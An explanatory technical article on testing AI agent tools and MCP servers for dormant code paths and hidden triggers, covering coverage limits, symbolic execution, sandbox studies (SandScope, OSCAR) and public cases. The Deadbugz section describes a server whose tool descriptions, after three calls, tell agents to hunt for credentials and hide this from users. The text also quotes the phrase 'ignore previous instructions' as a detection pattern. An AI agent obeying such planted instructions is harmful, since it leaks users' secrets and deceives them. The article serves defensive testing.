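# Triggering Dormant Code Paths When Testing the Tools of AI Agents

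## What a test run of an agent tool shows, and what it can miss

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and acts on things outside the model, for example by reading files, sending messages, changing records or running commands. The model itself only produces text, and the actions are carried out by *agent tools*, which are ordinary programs or functions that the agent can call. Anyone who wants to know beforehand whether a tool can delete a folder, for instance, has to find out what its code does. A common way is to run the tool in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which it cannot harm real systems, and watch what happens. One run shows what the tool did with one set of arguments, on one day, with the data present at the time, but the tool may do something else under other conditions.

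### How a call reaches the code

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling the tools that a server offers. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of MCP: the host, the client and the server. The host is the application the user works in, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop. Each client inside the host maintains a connection to one server. The server is the program that provides the tools, either on the user's machine or over a network.

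*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs tools, includes an example about the weather. The client requests the server's list of tools. The server returns a name (`get_weather`), a one-sentence description, and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool takes. In this case, the only argument is the location, given as text. When the user asks about New York, the model uses this listing to pick the tool and fill in the location. The client sends the call, the server runs the function behind the name, and the result goes back to the model.

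In this exchange, the model chooses a tool by its name, description and schema, all written by the server's author, and doesn't need to see the function itself. Nothing in the exchange stops the function from doing more than its description covers. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of tools whose descriptions and code disagree, recommends that developers disclose any behaviour that changes data or sends data outside.

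An agent can also get code from an *agent skill*, a package of instructions, scripts and dependencies that extends what it can do. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December (Anthropic, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file of instructions and an optional directory of scripts that the agent can run. The agent loads the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens, at startup. It loads the full instructions when it starts using the skill, and the scripts only when a task needs them. An agent can therefore use a skill many times without ever running some of its scripts.

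### Why a tester wants the side effects

A *side effect* is a change or disclosure that a tool causes beyond returning its answer, such as deleting a file or sending data somewhere. Whether a call may run unattended or should wait for a person's approval depends mostly on its side effects.

An MCP server can label each tool with four "hints", described on the project's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026): whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. A host might allow a read-only tool and show a warning before running a destructive one. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. But the server's author writes the labels, and a tool marked read-only can still delete files, so clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Even accurate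 labels carry little detail. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry and found that the label fields were widely used, but only as coarse hints.

Many destructive tools can run without a human check. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 repositories from the registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% interval, 82 to 95). Of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 have no approval step by default. When the researchers paired sampled destructive tools with the 25 applications among those hosts, 60.7% of the pairs let the call through without an enforced human decision.

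One remedy is for the host to ask the user about everything not labelled safe. Yao and colleagues calculated that this would cut the unapproved share to 5.4%, but for tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be, it would raise the share of pairs in which the user gets a question from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who face that many prompts may well stop reading them. Better information about what each tool does would let a host limit its questions to the calls that need them.

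Under their definition, a tool is destructive if at least one possible call to it would permanently delete or overwrite data, send a message, make a payment or run whatever command it is given. One recorded deletion can therefore be enough to classify a tool as destructive, but even a thousand harmless runs can't show that it isn't, because the next call might delete something.

### Running the code and reading it

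*Dynamic analysis* means running a program and recording what it does. The record of one run is a *trace*, which might list the files the tool opened, the addresses it contacted and the commands it started. A trace is good evidence of what the tool did during that run, but it has no entries for code that the run did not execute.

*Static analysis* means examining the code without running it. A tester who has the code can see every branch, but must work out which branches can actually run and what they would do. Simple versions of static analysis miss a lot. Yao and colleagues used a rule-based program to flag possibly destructive tools from their names, labels, descriptions and confirmation code. When they then listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Language models that read the flagged code closely did much better.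 Their verdict on whether a tool was destructive matched that of two human annotators for 51 of the 56 tools about which the annotators were sure. Several methods for reaching unexecuted code combine static analysis with running the tool.

### Branches, triggers and an invented example

A *branch* is a point where a program goes one way or another depending on a condition. A *path* is one complete route through the branches, and its *path condition* is the set of constraints on inputs and environment under which the program follows it. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives a simple example of a function that doubles a number *x* and does something of interest only if the result is 12. The path condition for that behavior is 2*x* = 12, which *x* = 6 satisfies.

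Agent tools have messier conditions. Take an invented example, a tool that synchronises a folder with remote storage:

```
def sync(folder, mode):
    upload_changes(folder)
    if mode == "mirror":
        if today().day == 1:
            if remote_copies(folder):
                delete_remote_copies(folder)
    return "done"
```

The tool deletes remote copies only when its text argument `mode` equals "mirror", the day is the first of the month, and remote copies exist. The path condition for deletion is

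mode = "mirror" ∧ day = 1 ∧ number of remote copies > 0

and its three parts live in three different places. The caller supplies the first, the clock the second, and the third depends on what earlier calls, or other programs, have left in storage.

Random testing will almost never trigger this path. Suppose the input schema asks for text without listing the permitted values. A tester who tries random strings of six lowercase letters hits "mirror" once in 26⁶ = 308,915,776 attempts on average. The first of the month falls on 12 days out of 365, so a random string on a random day meets both conditions about once in 9.4 billion attempts. If the sandbox starts with empty storage, as a fresh sandbox often does, the tool deletes nothing even when both conditions are met.

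A *dormant path* is a route through the code that ordinary runs do not take, and its *trigger* is the condition that must hold for it to run. Most programs have many dormant paths, a lot of them for good reasons, such as error handling, administrator modes and jobs that clean up old data. The MCP specification has an example of a tool that rejects a departure date because it has already passed, which is a harmless branch that depends on the current date. The deletion in the invented tool could be a sensible monthly cleanup. Some code is unreachable by mistake. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a classification of reported bugs, counts 19 issues in which servers failed to offer their tools in usable form, including tools that exist in the code but that no client can discover.

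Whether a code path runs can also depend on the host. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose drop-database tool asks the user to confirm if the host can relay the question, and otherwise drops the database without asking. A tester whose host relays questions would miss the path that would run in Cline or LibreChat, which by default neither relay such questions nor prompt the user before MCP calls.

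A *logic bomb* is unwanted code that somebody has deliberately placed behind a trigger without telling the user. Trial software that stops working after thirty days does not normally count, since the user knows about the limit. In 2019, a Siemens contractor pleaded guilty to planting logic bombs that made the contractor's programs malfunction after a certain time. The company had to pay for repairs, and nobody discovered the scheme for two years. In code, a logic bomb and a legitimate monthly cleanup can look much alike. They differ in what the author intended and disclosed. A trace of the deletion can't establish either, but it does give the tester a reason to ask.

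### What coverage measures

*Coverage* is the share of a program's parts that a set of test runs has executed, and it depends on what counts as a part. Line coverage counts lines of code, function coverage counts functions, branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision (two for an `if`), and path coverage counts complete routes through the code.

The body of `sync` has six lines, three decisions with six outcomes in total, and four paths. The tool has four functions of its own. The cumulative coverage from four successive test runs would be as follows.

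| Run added | Lines | Branch outcomes | Functions | Paths | Deletion seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mode "copy", any day | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | no |
| mode "mirror", on the 15th | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | no |
| mode "mirror", on the 1st, storage empty | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | no |
| mode "mirror", on the 1st, copies present | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | yes |

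After three runs, the tester has covered 83% of lines and 83% of branch outcomes but has not seen the deletion, the one effect that would change the decision about approval. Coverage is even more misleading in a longer program. If the tool had 400 lines and the runs reached every line except the one that performs the deletion, line coverage would be 99.75%.

Even full line coverage can leave an action untested. Suppose a single line of the tool sends requests to the storage service, with the action ("upload" or "delete") as a variable. An ordinary upload executes that line, so the coverage report marks it as covered even if no run has requested a deletion.

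Tests can run a faulty line of code many times without exposing the fault. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run a faulty line in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, five million times without catching the problem, which was 16 years old and has since been patched by the maintainers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program goes wrong only when a single frame of video consists of 65,536 slices. Real video uses a handful, so the tests kept running the line without the value that triggers the fault.

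FFmpeg's testers at least had a clear signal to watch for, since a memory fault tends to crash the program. A test's *oracle* is the rule for deciding whether an observed run shows unwanted behaviour. Checking for a crash works as an oracle for memory faults, but it would not catch `sync`, which would delete the remote copies, return "done" and exit normally.

Path coverage is the measure closest to what a tester wants, but it is feasible only for small programs. Each independent two-way branch doubles the number of paths, so 20 in a row give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. Testing them all at one run per second would take twelve days. Thirty branches give more than a billion paths, which would take 34 years. In the 20-branch example, two runs are enough for 100% branch coverage if every condition is true in one run and false in the other, but the remaining 1,048,574 paths are still untested.

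Bailey and Nicholas point out that a loop whose length depends on an unknown input can produce unlimited paths, and that analysis programs usually limit how many rounds they follow, at the risk of missing whatever happens only after many rounds. Other paths can never run because their conditions contradict each other. No general procedure can identify all of these, so the tester often does not know how many paths 100% coverage would include.

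A tool's behaviour can also depend on earlier calls, because a server may keep data from one call to the next. The MCP specification gives the example of a shopping cart that one call creates and later calls fill. MCP forbids a server to change its list of tools as a side effect of earlier requests, but this rule doesn't cover the behaviour of the code. A tester who makes each call once, in a fresh sandbox, tests it only as the first call in a sequence.

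### Ways to reach a dormant path

*A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) notes that a run on specific inputs explores a single path. Researchers have tried to get around this limit in several ways.

- *Fuzzing* runs the program on many automatically generated inputs, in the hope that some of them take new branches.
- *Symbolic execution* runs the program on unknowns instead of values, collects the path condition of each route, and hands it to a *constraint solver*, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.
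- *Concolic execution* runs the program on real values while collecting the constraints, then solves for inputs that would take another branch.
- *Multipath execution* saves the program's state at a branch and explores both outcomes.
- *Forced execution* makes the program take a branch whether or not its condition holds.
- With *model-written inputs*, a language model studies the tool's description or code and proposes calls that might reach the untested parts.

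For `sync`, a solver could produce the word "mirror" from the comparison in the code, and a language model could probably guess it from the same line. Choosing the right argument is not enough to meet the other two conditions. The tester has to set the sandbox's clock to the first of the month and put copies into the storage before the call, or force the branches, which may produce a run that could never occur in use.

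## A call count, a date and a secret input: three public cases of hidden triggers

In each of three public cases, whether the harmful code ran depended mainly on one condition: a number of calls, a date, or an input that only the attacker could produce. The first case concerns an MCP server, and the other two concern ordinary software libraries. Agent tools use such libraries too, and run whatever code comes with them.

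### Deadbugz: three calls, then new instructions

On 12 August 2026, the security company Pillar Security disclosed a campaign to connect developers' AI agents to a malicious MCP server. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes how the server worked. It offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it, and counted each client's tool calls. Once the count reached three, the server answered any further request for its tool list with altered descriptions. These instructed the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide the search from the user. The server's *prompts*, ready-made instructions that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools, changed in the same way.

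The server's own tools did not have to open a credential file, because a successful attack would make the agent open it with whatever file-reading tools it had. A tester who ran the server in a sandbox and recorded the files it opened could see nothing wrong, even after the third call. The evidence was in the text that the server returned, so the tester's oracle had to check that text. A tester could also connect an agent and watch whether it tried to access fake credentials, a kind of decoy that the SkillSentry system uses to test agent skills.

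The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests. One GitHub account submitted 23 of them to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed the configuration to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two proposed entries in directories or listings. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had been merged through GitHub's merge function. Fogel does not report that any agent handed over credentials, so Deadbugz is better evidence of how a trigger can work than of how much harm this one did.

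Pillar's researchers confirmed the trigger in two ways. They sent the live server harmless text requests, and after three ordinary results, a request for a prompt returned the credential-seeking instructions. They also read the server's public source code, which contains both the three-call condition and the altered text. They needed the source to tell whether the change depended on the number of calls, the time elapsed or something else, and the live test to confirm that the remote service was running that code.

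Reaching this path takes more calls than a quick check usually includes. Trying each of the two tools once makes two calls, one short of the threshold. Making each call in a fresh sandbox also fails, because the server keeps its count in memory and a restarted copy begins again at zero. After the third call, the tester must also request the tool list or a prompt again, because further tool calls alone do not reveal the change.

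A clean run of *n* calls rules out a threshold of *n* or lower, but not a higher one. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) models the general case, in which a server behaves well up to any chosen number of calls. Running more calls is at least quick, since a thousand take about 17 minutes at one per second.

The altered text was in the Deadbugz server from the start, so a longer test could have found it. Fogel contrasts this with a 2025 case in which a counterfeit email package gained users before an update added code that secretly copied outgoing mail, which no test of the earlier version could have found. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes other malicious servers that pose as cryptocurrency tools and launch data-stealing software on Windows before the agent's first tool call. Starting one in a Windows sandbox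 should be enough to record the attack.

### Listing the tools twice

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes a test for roughly the kind of change that Deadbugz made. Padilla ran it on 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, using a program called Corvus. Corvus lists a server's tools and records each tool's name and a *hash* of its schema, a short fingerprint that changes when the schema does. It lists the tools again after 30 seconds or after calling one of them. Corvus reports a finding if the names or hashes differ and the server has not sent the notification that MCP provides for such changes.

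A finding shows that the server changed its tool list within one session without announcing it. That is a good reason to look closer, although a bug or an ordinary update could also cause it. If there is no finding, we know only that the tool names and schemas were the same at two moments, 30 seconds or one call apart.

Judging by its published description, this test alone would probably have missed the change in the Deadbugz server. It makes one call, and the threshold is three. Corvus also compares names and schemas, but Deadbugz rewrote descriptions, which would not change the hash if it covers only the input schema. Finally, the Deadbugz source declares support for change notifications, and Corvus does not report a change that the server has announced.

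Corvus's other tests call tools, which might take a server past its threshold. If that happens before the first listing, both listings contain the altered text and match. Corvus might still catch the text, because it separately searches descriptions for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A stricter version of the repeated listing would compare the full text of descriptions and prompts after every call, and would inspect any announced change.

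Padilla does not report the accuracy of individual tests. In the category that includes the repeated listing, Corvus had findings on 47 of the 414 servers, but this category also covers servers whose descriptions contained suspicious instructions from the start. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many servers change their tools partway through a session.

### A date in 2027 or 2028

Repeated calls alone would not have triggered the harmful code in nine libraries that the security company Socket reported in November 2025. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes the libraries, which were on NuGet, the public registry of code packages for Microsoft's .NET platform. One publisher had uploaded them in 2023 and 2024, together with three harmless packages, and the nine had 9,488 downloads. Most are database libraries that work as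 advertised, with about 20 harmful lines among thousands of useful ones.

The harmful lines run with each database query and compare the computer's date with a fixed one. The fixed date is 8 August 2027 in one SQL Server package, and 29 November 2028 in another SQL Server package and the PostgreSQL and SQLite versions. As of December 2026, neither date has arrived. From the fixed date on, each query has about a one-in-five chance of shutting down the whole program. The packages were still on NuGet when Pandya's report came out. They have since been removed, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*, but removal does not delete installed copies.

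A tester has to change the sandbox's clock and then repeat the query. With the clock set to 2029, a single query still passes four times out of five. The chance that *n* queries all pass is 0.8ⁿ, which is 11% for ten queries and falls below 1% at 21. This trigger is in one respect easier to reach than the monthly deletion in the invented `sync` tool, because any date after the threshold works, so one run with the clock set far ahead covers every earlier starting date.

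The ninth package imitates an extension to a library for Siemens industrial controllers. Its date condition is reversed, so the random shutdowns begin at installation and stop on 6 June 2028. A tester who ran it only with the clock set to 2029 would have missed these shutdowns, so it is sensible to run the code at today's date as well as a distant one.

The same package has a second harmful function with a much shorter delay. Starting 30 to 90 minutes after the program launches, about 80% of its write commands to the controller fail, while the program carries on as though they had worked. Setting the clock before launch does not help, because the delay counts from launch. The tester has to wait, or move the clock forward during the run, and then read the value back from the controller to check whether the write took effect. The random shutdowns would probably have drawn attention first.

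An agent tool built on one of these libraries would inherit the trigger even if its own code were short and harmless. Reading the dependencies can save a lot of guessing, because most of the packages contain the trigger date in readable form. A person or a scanner looking for date comparisons could find it, and the tester would then know where to set the clock. Pandya recommends monitoring dependencies for such logic.

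### An input that search cannot find

Even a tester who knows the exact condition that triggers the xz Utils backdoor cannot produce an input that meets it. xz Utils is a set of data-compression programs and libraries that many Linux systems include. In 2024, it emerged that someone had hidden a backdoor in it, aimed at OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, describes how the backdoor handles a login attempt. The backdoor intercepts a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys. It treats a large number inside the key as a possible container for a command and runs a quick arithmetic check on it. If the number passes, the backdoor decrypts the contents and checks a *digital signature*. Only someone with a particular private key can produce a valid signature. The backdoor contains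 only the matching public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to produce one.

The signature also covers a hash of the server's public key, so a researcher who recorded a genuine command from the attacker could not replay it against a different server. When all the checks pass, the attacker can log in with any password or run commands on the machine.

The signature scheme, Ed448, is designed so that forging a signature takes on the order of 2²²⁴ (about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷) operations. At a billion operations per second, that would take nearly 10⁵¹ years. Trying every six-letter string in the `sync` example at the same rate would take a third of a second. Testers can rule out call thresholds one at a time and future dates many at a time, but they can't make useful progress towards a valid signature by trying random inputs.

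Calculating the input from the code, as the MineSweeper system does for some triggers, would not help either. The path condition is simply that the signature must be valid for this command and this server under the attacker's public key. But finding a solution would mean forging the signature, which the signature scheme is designed to prevent.

The remaining options are to read the code behind the branch or to force the program into it. Kaspersky's analysts read the code. They reconstructed the public key, which the attacker had scattered over 456 machine instructions, and worked out each command without the private key. Forced execution would get a sandboxed program past the check, but the code that follows reads a command from the incoming data, so the tester would have to supply a meaningful one to see the effect.

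The tester would also need to keep a record outside the program. The backdoor can replace OpenSSH's log message about an accepted login with one about a failed attempt, so someone relying on that log could trigger the backdoor and conclude that nothing had happened.

### Checking again after approval

Users can reach a call threshold that testers missed just by using the tool, so a client that keeps checking a server after approval can catch some changes without anyone knowing the trigger. Fogel recommends that clients fingerprint the tool definitions when the user approves a server, show the user any later change, and require renewed approval before the changed tool can influence sensitive actions. This should work against Deadbugz whatever the call threshold, provided that the fingerprint includes the descriptions and the client checks prompts in the same way.

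A server can influence how often a client requests the tool list by sending change notifications. A proposal from the Model Context Protocol project would also let a server state how long its list counts as fresh. The interval hardly matters for this defence, because altered text that the client never fetches cannot reach the model. Comparing the text at each fetch is therefore enough.

In March 2026, however, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, noted that current clients did not alert users to changed definitions. Clients cannot detect these changes by comparing versions in the official public registry, because it does not hold tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, checked all 72,606 of its version records and found none. Other details in the records change often. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description,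 packages or network endpoint, and 370 had moved their remote service to a different host under the same name.

Most of these changes are presumably ordinary maintenance, and users who get too many warnings about harmless updates may approve a harmful one as well. The number of warnings might be tolerable. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that only about 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. But these descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, and Bharti did not observe the tool definitions that a model reads, which may change at a different rate.

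Comparing definitions would not have caught the other two triggers, which change what the code does but not names, descriptions or schemas. A client can compare behaviour instead. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a tool's responses to a set of test calls at approval, then repeats the calls later. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the servers' version numbers. The researchers found no evidence of malice. Three of the seven were weather tools with new content, and another three gave differently worded error messages after a reinstall brought in a different version of a validation library.

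Repeating the calls can expose a difference only if at least one of them reaches it. In an experiment with deliberately altered tools, two tools passed no matter how many recorded calls the researchers repeated, because none of the calls triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools had memory, and the calls queried data that none of them had created. Chen and colleagues also note that their method misses side effects that leave the response unchanged.

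A fixed version number does not guarantee fixed code, either. Zorz reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) that, in tests at the security company Corelight, one MCP server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks while its own version stayed the same. The changes affected 23 of its 69 packages. Corelight then froze the dependencies of five servers by installing each one once, from a list of exact hashes. It started the servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and the installed packages matched the list every time.

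Freezing makes an earlier test more relevant, because the code that runs is the code that was tested. It also keeps old faults in place. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already behind the current releases, some of them security-sensitive. Users cannot freeze a remote server, such as the one in most of the Deadbugz pull requests, because its operator can change the code at any time. A frozen copy of the NuGet packages would still begin shutting programs down on its trigger date.

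## SandScope: how much of 100 MCP repositories a sandbox could exercise

A tester has to get a server running before testing it for hidden triggers, and many published MCP servers do not start without help. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used their automatic system, SandScope, to try to start the server from each of the 100 most popular MCP server repositories on GitHub and call some of its tools. SandScope got 35 of the servers running.

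SandScope mainly looks for one kind of side effect, a tool passing private data to the model. Even a harmless tool can do this. A web page might contain an instruction to read a login key "for debugging", and if the agent follows it, a file-reading tool will return the key. The model can then include the key in later tool calls.

### Planting marks and looking for them

SandScope plants *marks*, unique strings that would not otherwise appear in a tool's output. It puts them in files the server can read, in environment variables (settings a program inherits when it starts, often including keys), and in the arguments of the calls it makes. Each place gets a different mark, so a mark in the output shows where the data came from.

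SandScope then starts the server, opens an MCP session and requests the list of tools. It ranks the tools by their names, descriptions and schemas, calls the most promising ones, and records every message. If a call fails, it tries the next tool, until it runs out of time or reaches its limit on calls. Finally, it searches for the marks in the text that a model would read. The search also catches fragments, marks broken up by separators, and three simple encodings, but it would miss an encrypted or summarised mark.

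The researchers first tested SandScope on 30 small programs whose behaviour they knew. It found 16 of the 18 cases it should have found and raised no false alarms on the other 12. Both programs it missed imitated malware that contacts its operator, and their output contained no sign of the contact.

A finding is therefore good evidence that data reached the output, but Tan and colleagues state that the absence of a finding does not show that no data reached it.

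### How it picks tools and arguments

SandScope prioritizes tools that appear to list, read or report something. It skips any tool whose name or description suggests deleting, writing, creating, updating, installing, executing or deploying. It derives the arguments for each call from the tool's schema using fixed rules.

| Argument in the schema | Value that SandScope supplies |
|---|---|
| Text | a mark |
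| File path | the path of a marked file |
| Number | a small constant |
| True or false | true |
| Choice from a list | the first option |
| Object with required fields | each field filled by the same rules |

These rules usually produce a correctly formed call without anyone having to study the tool. But they aren't based on the tool's code, so they reach a particular branch only by chance.

The invented `sync` tool, which deletes remote copies in "mirror" mode on the first of the month, illustrates this limitation. If the tool's description mentions the deletion, SandScope skips the tool. If the description mentions only synchronising a folder, SandScope may call it. When the schema accepts any text for `mode`, SandScope passes a mark, which does not equal "mirror". When the schema lists "copy" and then "mirror", SandScope passes "copy". In both cases, the call skips the body of the outer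 `if` and never reaches the date check. If the schema listed "mirror" first, the call would reach the date check but stop there on most days.

The rule for true-or-false arguments can have a similar effect. For example, a cleanup tool may require a `dry_run` setting that previews a deletion without performing it. SandScope sets it to true, so only the preview runs.

Even if a test happened to call `sync` on the first of the month, with copies in storage, SandScope would find little evidence of the deletion. `sync` returns "done", which contains no mark. SandScope can also record attempted connections, but an ordinary upload contacts the same storage service as a deletion.

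Skipping destructive tools is sensible when the server could damage something. SandScope can restrict programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format, to the files and settings it grants them. But it ran most of the real servers as ordinary processes, which have no such protection unless the tester adds a separate sandbox. In a disposable sandbox with nothing valuable in it, skipping destructive tools excludes the calls whose effects a tester most needs to see.

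MCP's own safety labels would not have been a much better guide. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools on 195 running servers had no labels, so a tester who called only tools labelled safe would skip most of them.

### Most failures came before the first tool call

SandScope found something to try running in 91 of the 100 repositories and succeeded in 35 of those 91, a rate of 38.5%. Tan and colleagues divide the repositories into dedicated MCP servers and a broader group that includes examples, libraries and partial integrations.

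| Repositories | Tried | Ran | Build failed | Startup failed | Call failed or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated servers | 42 | 28 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Broader group | 49 | 7 | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| All | 91 | 35 | 19 | 31 | 6 |

Of the 56 failures, 50 happened while SandScope was building the program or starting the server, so no choice of arguments could have prevented them. Typical causes were missing dependencies, unclear startup instructions, and credential requirements. SandScope succeeded on 66.7% of dedicated servers. The overall rate is lower partly because some repositories were never meant to run as standalone servers.

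Popular repositories may also be easier to start than most. Afsar randomly selected 400 servers from the official registry that were listed as active, distributed through npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages) and meant to run on the user's machine. Afsar tried each server once, without fixing it or supplying credentials, and 48.8% completed the opening exchange of an MCP session, compared with 66.7% of 24 hand-picked servers in the same test. In the random sample, 53 servers failed because credentials were missing, and 150 failed to start or complete the exchange for other reasons.

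The share of servers that start also varies with programming language. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tried to start 7,222 local servers and succeeded with 86.3% of those in Python and 72.7% of those in Node.js, but only 23.5% in Go and 11.9% in Rust. In SandScope, more of the npm servers ran (25 of 54) than of the Python ones (8 of 24), so which of the two does better depends on the sample or the installation method. Only 2 of SandScope's 11 Go servers ran, and neither of its two Rust servers did. Studies of running servers therefore tend to describe Python and JavaScript servers, and a dormant path in a Go server is more likely to go untested because the server did not start.

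AI agents can repair some of these failures. The MCPZoo project uses them to get servers running, and *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 37,288 of its 64,611 distinct servers, about 58%, can now be tested by running them. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process used for an earlier release. An agent examines the code and its dependencies, writes instructions for building a container, reads the error log if the build fails, and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit. The server then has to run and respond to basic requests, such as one for its list of tools. A server could pass this check even if most of its tools need an account the tester lacks.

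Repair does not help with remote servers, because their operators keep the code. In August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in the official registry were available only remotely, according to Afsar. A tester can call a remote server's tools, but can't set the server's clock or watch which files it opens.

### What the deeper pass found

Tan and colleagues then ran a second pass on the 35 working servers, with more calls and the argument rules described above. This time 33 ran. At least one mark reached the output in 12 of those servers, and SandScope recorded 60 such cases across them.

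These cases differ a lot in seriousness. One server's tool for inspecting its environment returned the mark that SandScope had planted in an environment variable. A real key in the same place would have reached the model. Another server received a made-up repository name containing a mark, failed to find the repository, and repeated the name in its error message. This is normal for an error message and reveals nothing the caller did not already know. The total of 60 includes both kinds, so it is not a count of vulnerabilities.

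The researchers also used the second pass to compare what the tools were supposed to do with what they did. A server counted as declaring network use if the name, description or schema of at least one tool suggested that it might contact an outside service. Its network use counted as observed if SandScope recorded an attempted connection or found an explicit sign of an outgoing request in the output.

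| | Network use observed | Not observed |
|---|---|---|
| Network use declared | 5 | 14 |
| Not declared | 4 | 10 |

SandScope observed network use in only five of the 19 servers that declared it. Network use in the other 14 is *untested*. Their networking code may run only with a valid account, a realistic argument or several calls in a particular order, and some of it may belong to tools that SandScope skipped on purpose. Labelling these servers "no network access" based on this run would probably be wrong for most of them, since their descriptions suggest that they use the network.

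In four servers, the run showed network use that had not been identified in their descriptions. One of them offered a desktop configuration tool with no apparent need for the network, yet it tried to connect to an outside host that provides browser support. Its description may have been incomplete, or the program that classified the descriptions may have made a mistake. For the ten servers with neither declared nor observed use, we know only that their descriptions did not suggest network use and that these particular calls produced no sign of it.

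The 35 servers from the first pass listed 539 tools. SandScope found another 588 by searching for tool definitions in the source code of 36 repositories it could not run. Of these 1,127 tools, 886 had at least one declared ability that matters for security, such as access to files, databases or the network. The tools appear to have these abilities based on their descriptions and definitions, but no call has confirmed them.

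These figures all count repositories, servers and tools, so they don't measure branch coverage. A server whose only tool is `sync` would count as a success after one call with `mode` set to "copy", which takes one of the six branch outcomes and deletes nothing. SandScope could therefore begin to explore branches in 38.5% of the repositories, but the share of branches it explored could be far smaller.

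### OSCAR: calling every function

OSCAR, an earlier system, is much less selective about what it calls. Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks*, built it to find malicious packages on npm and its Python equivalent, PyPI. It installs each package in a separate container, imports all its modules, and then calls the functions and class methods they expose, regardless of their names.

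OSCAR chooses arguments by combining random values with each function's parameter names, default values and likely types, which it gets from the source code. It tracks what the code does to files, the network and other processes by intercepting selected library functions and monitoring the operating system. Rules then flag suspicious actions, such as reading a password file or contacting a known malicious address. The rules do not depend on what a function returns, so they could catch a harmful function that returns "done" if its harmful action matches a rule.

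In tests on 500 malicious and 1,500 harmless packages from each of npm and PyPI, OSCAR caught 459 of the malicious npm packages (92%) with three false alarms, and 423 of the malicious PyPI packages (85%) with four. GuardDog, a static scanner, caught 472 of the malicious PyPI packages but also flagged 61 harmless ones.

OSCAR's advantage was clearer on harmless packages that look dangerous, such as those with deliberately hard-to-read code or those that download and run other programs. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 3% of these, while the static tools averaged between 33% and 42%. The financial technology company Ant Group used OSCAR on its copies of the two registries from January 2023 to June 2024 and identified 10,404 malicious packages on npm and 1,235 on PyPI.

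These are strong results for finding malware, but they don't measure how often OSCAR reaches a dormant path. Much malicious code runs as soon as someone installs or imports the package, whatever the test arguments. Zheng and colleagues report that some of the packages OSCAR missed hid harmful code in functions with complex parameters, for which it could not construct suitable arguments. Others failed to install, or targeted Windows while OSCAR's sandbox runs Linux.

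Zheng and colleagues expect malicious code behind complex parameters to be rare, because code that is hard to trigger seldom helps the attacker. This is plausible for unusual arguments but less convincing for the third call in Deadbugz or the dates in the NuGet packages, since ordinary users eventually meet those conditions and a short test usually does not. A benchmark of known malicious packages can't show how rare such code is, because it leaves out any package whose trigger nobody has found. The argument also has little bearing on legitimate tools, whose developers may have good reasons to put a deletion behind a rare condition.

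OSCAR would call `sync` regardless of its description, but a random string is almost as unlikely as one of SandScope's marks to be "mirror". Neither system chooses a call's arguments based on the branches the previous call took. Coverage-guided fuzzing, the basis of the backdoor detector ROSA, does this by keeping inputs that reach new code and varying them.

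## ROSA: fuzzing a program to find hidden backdoors

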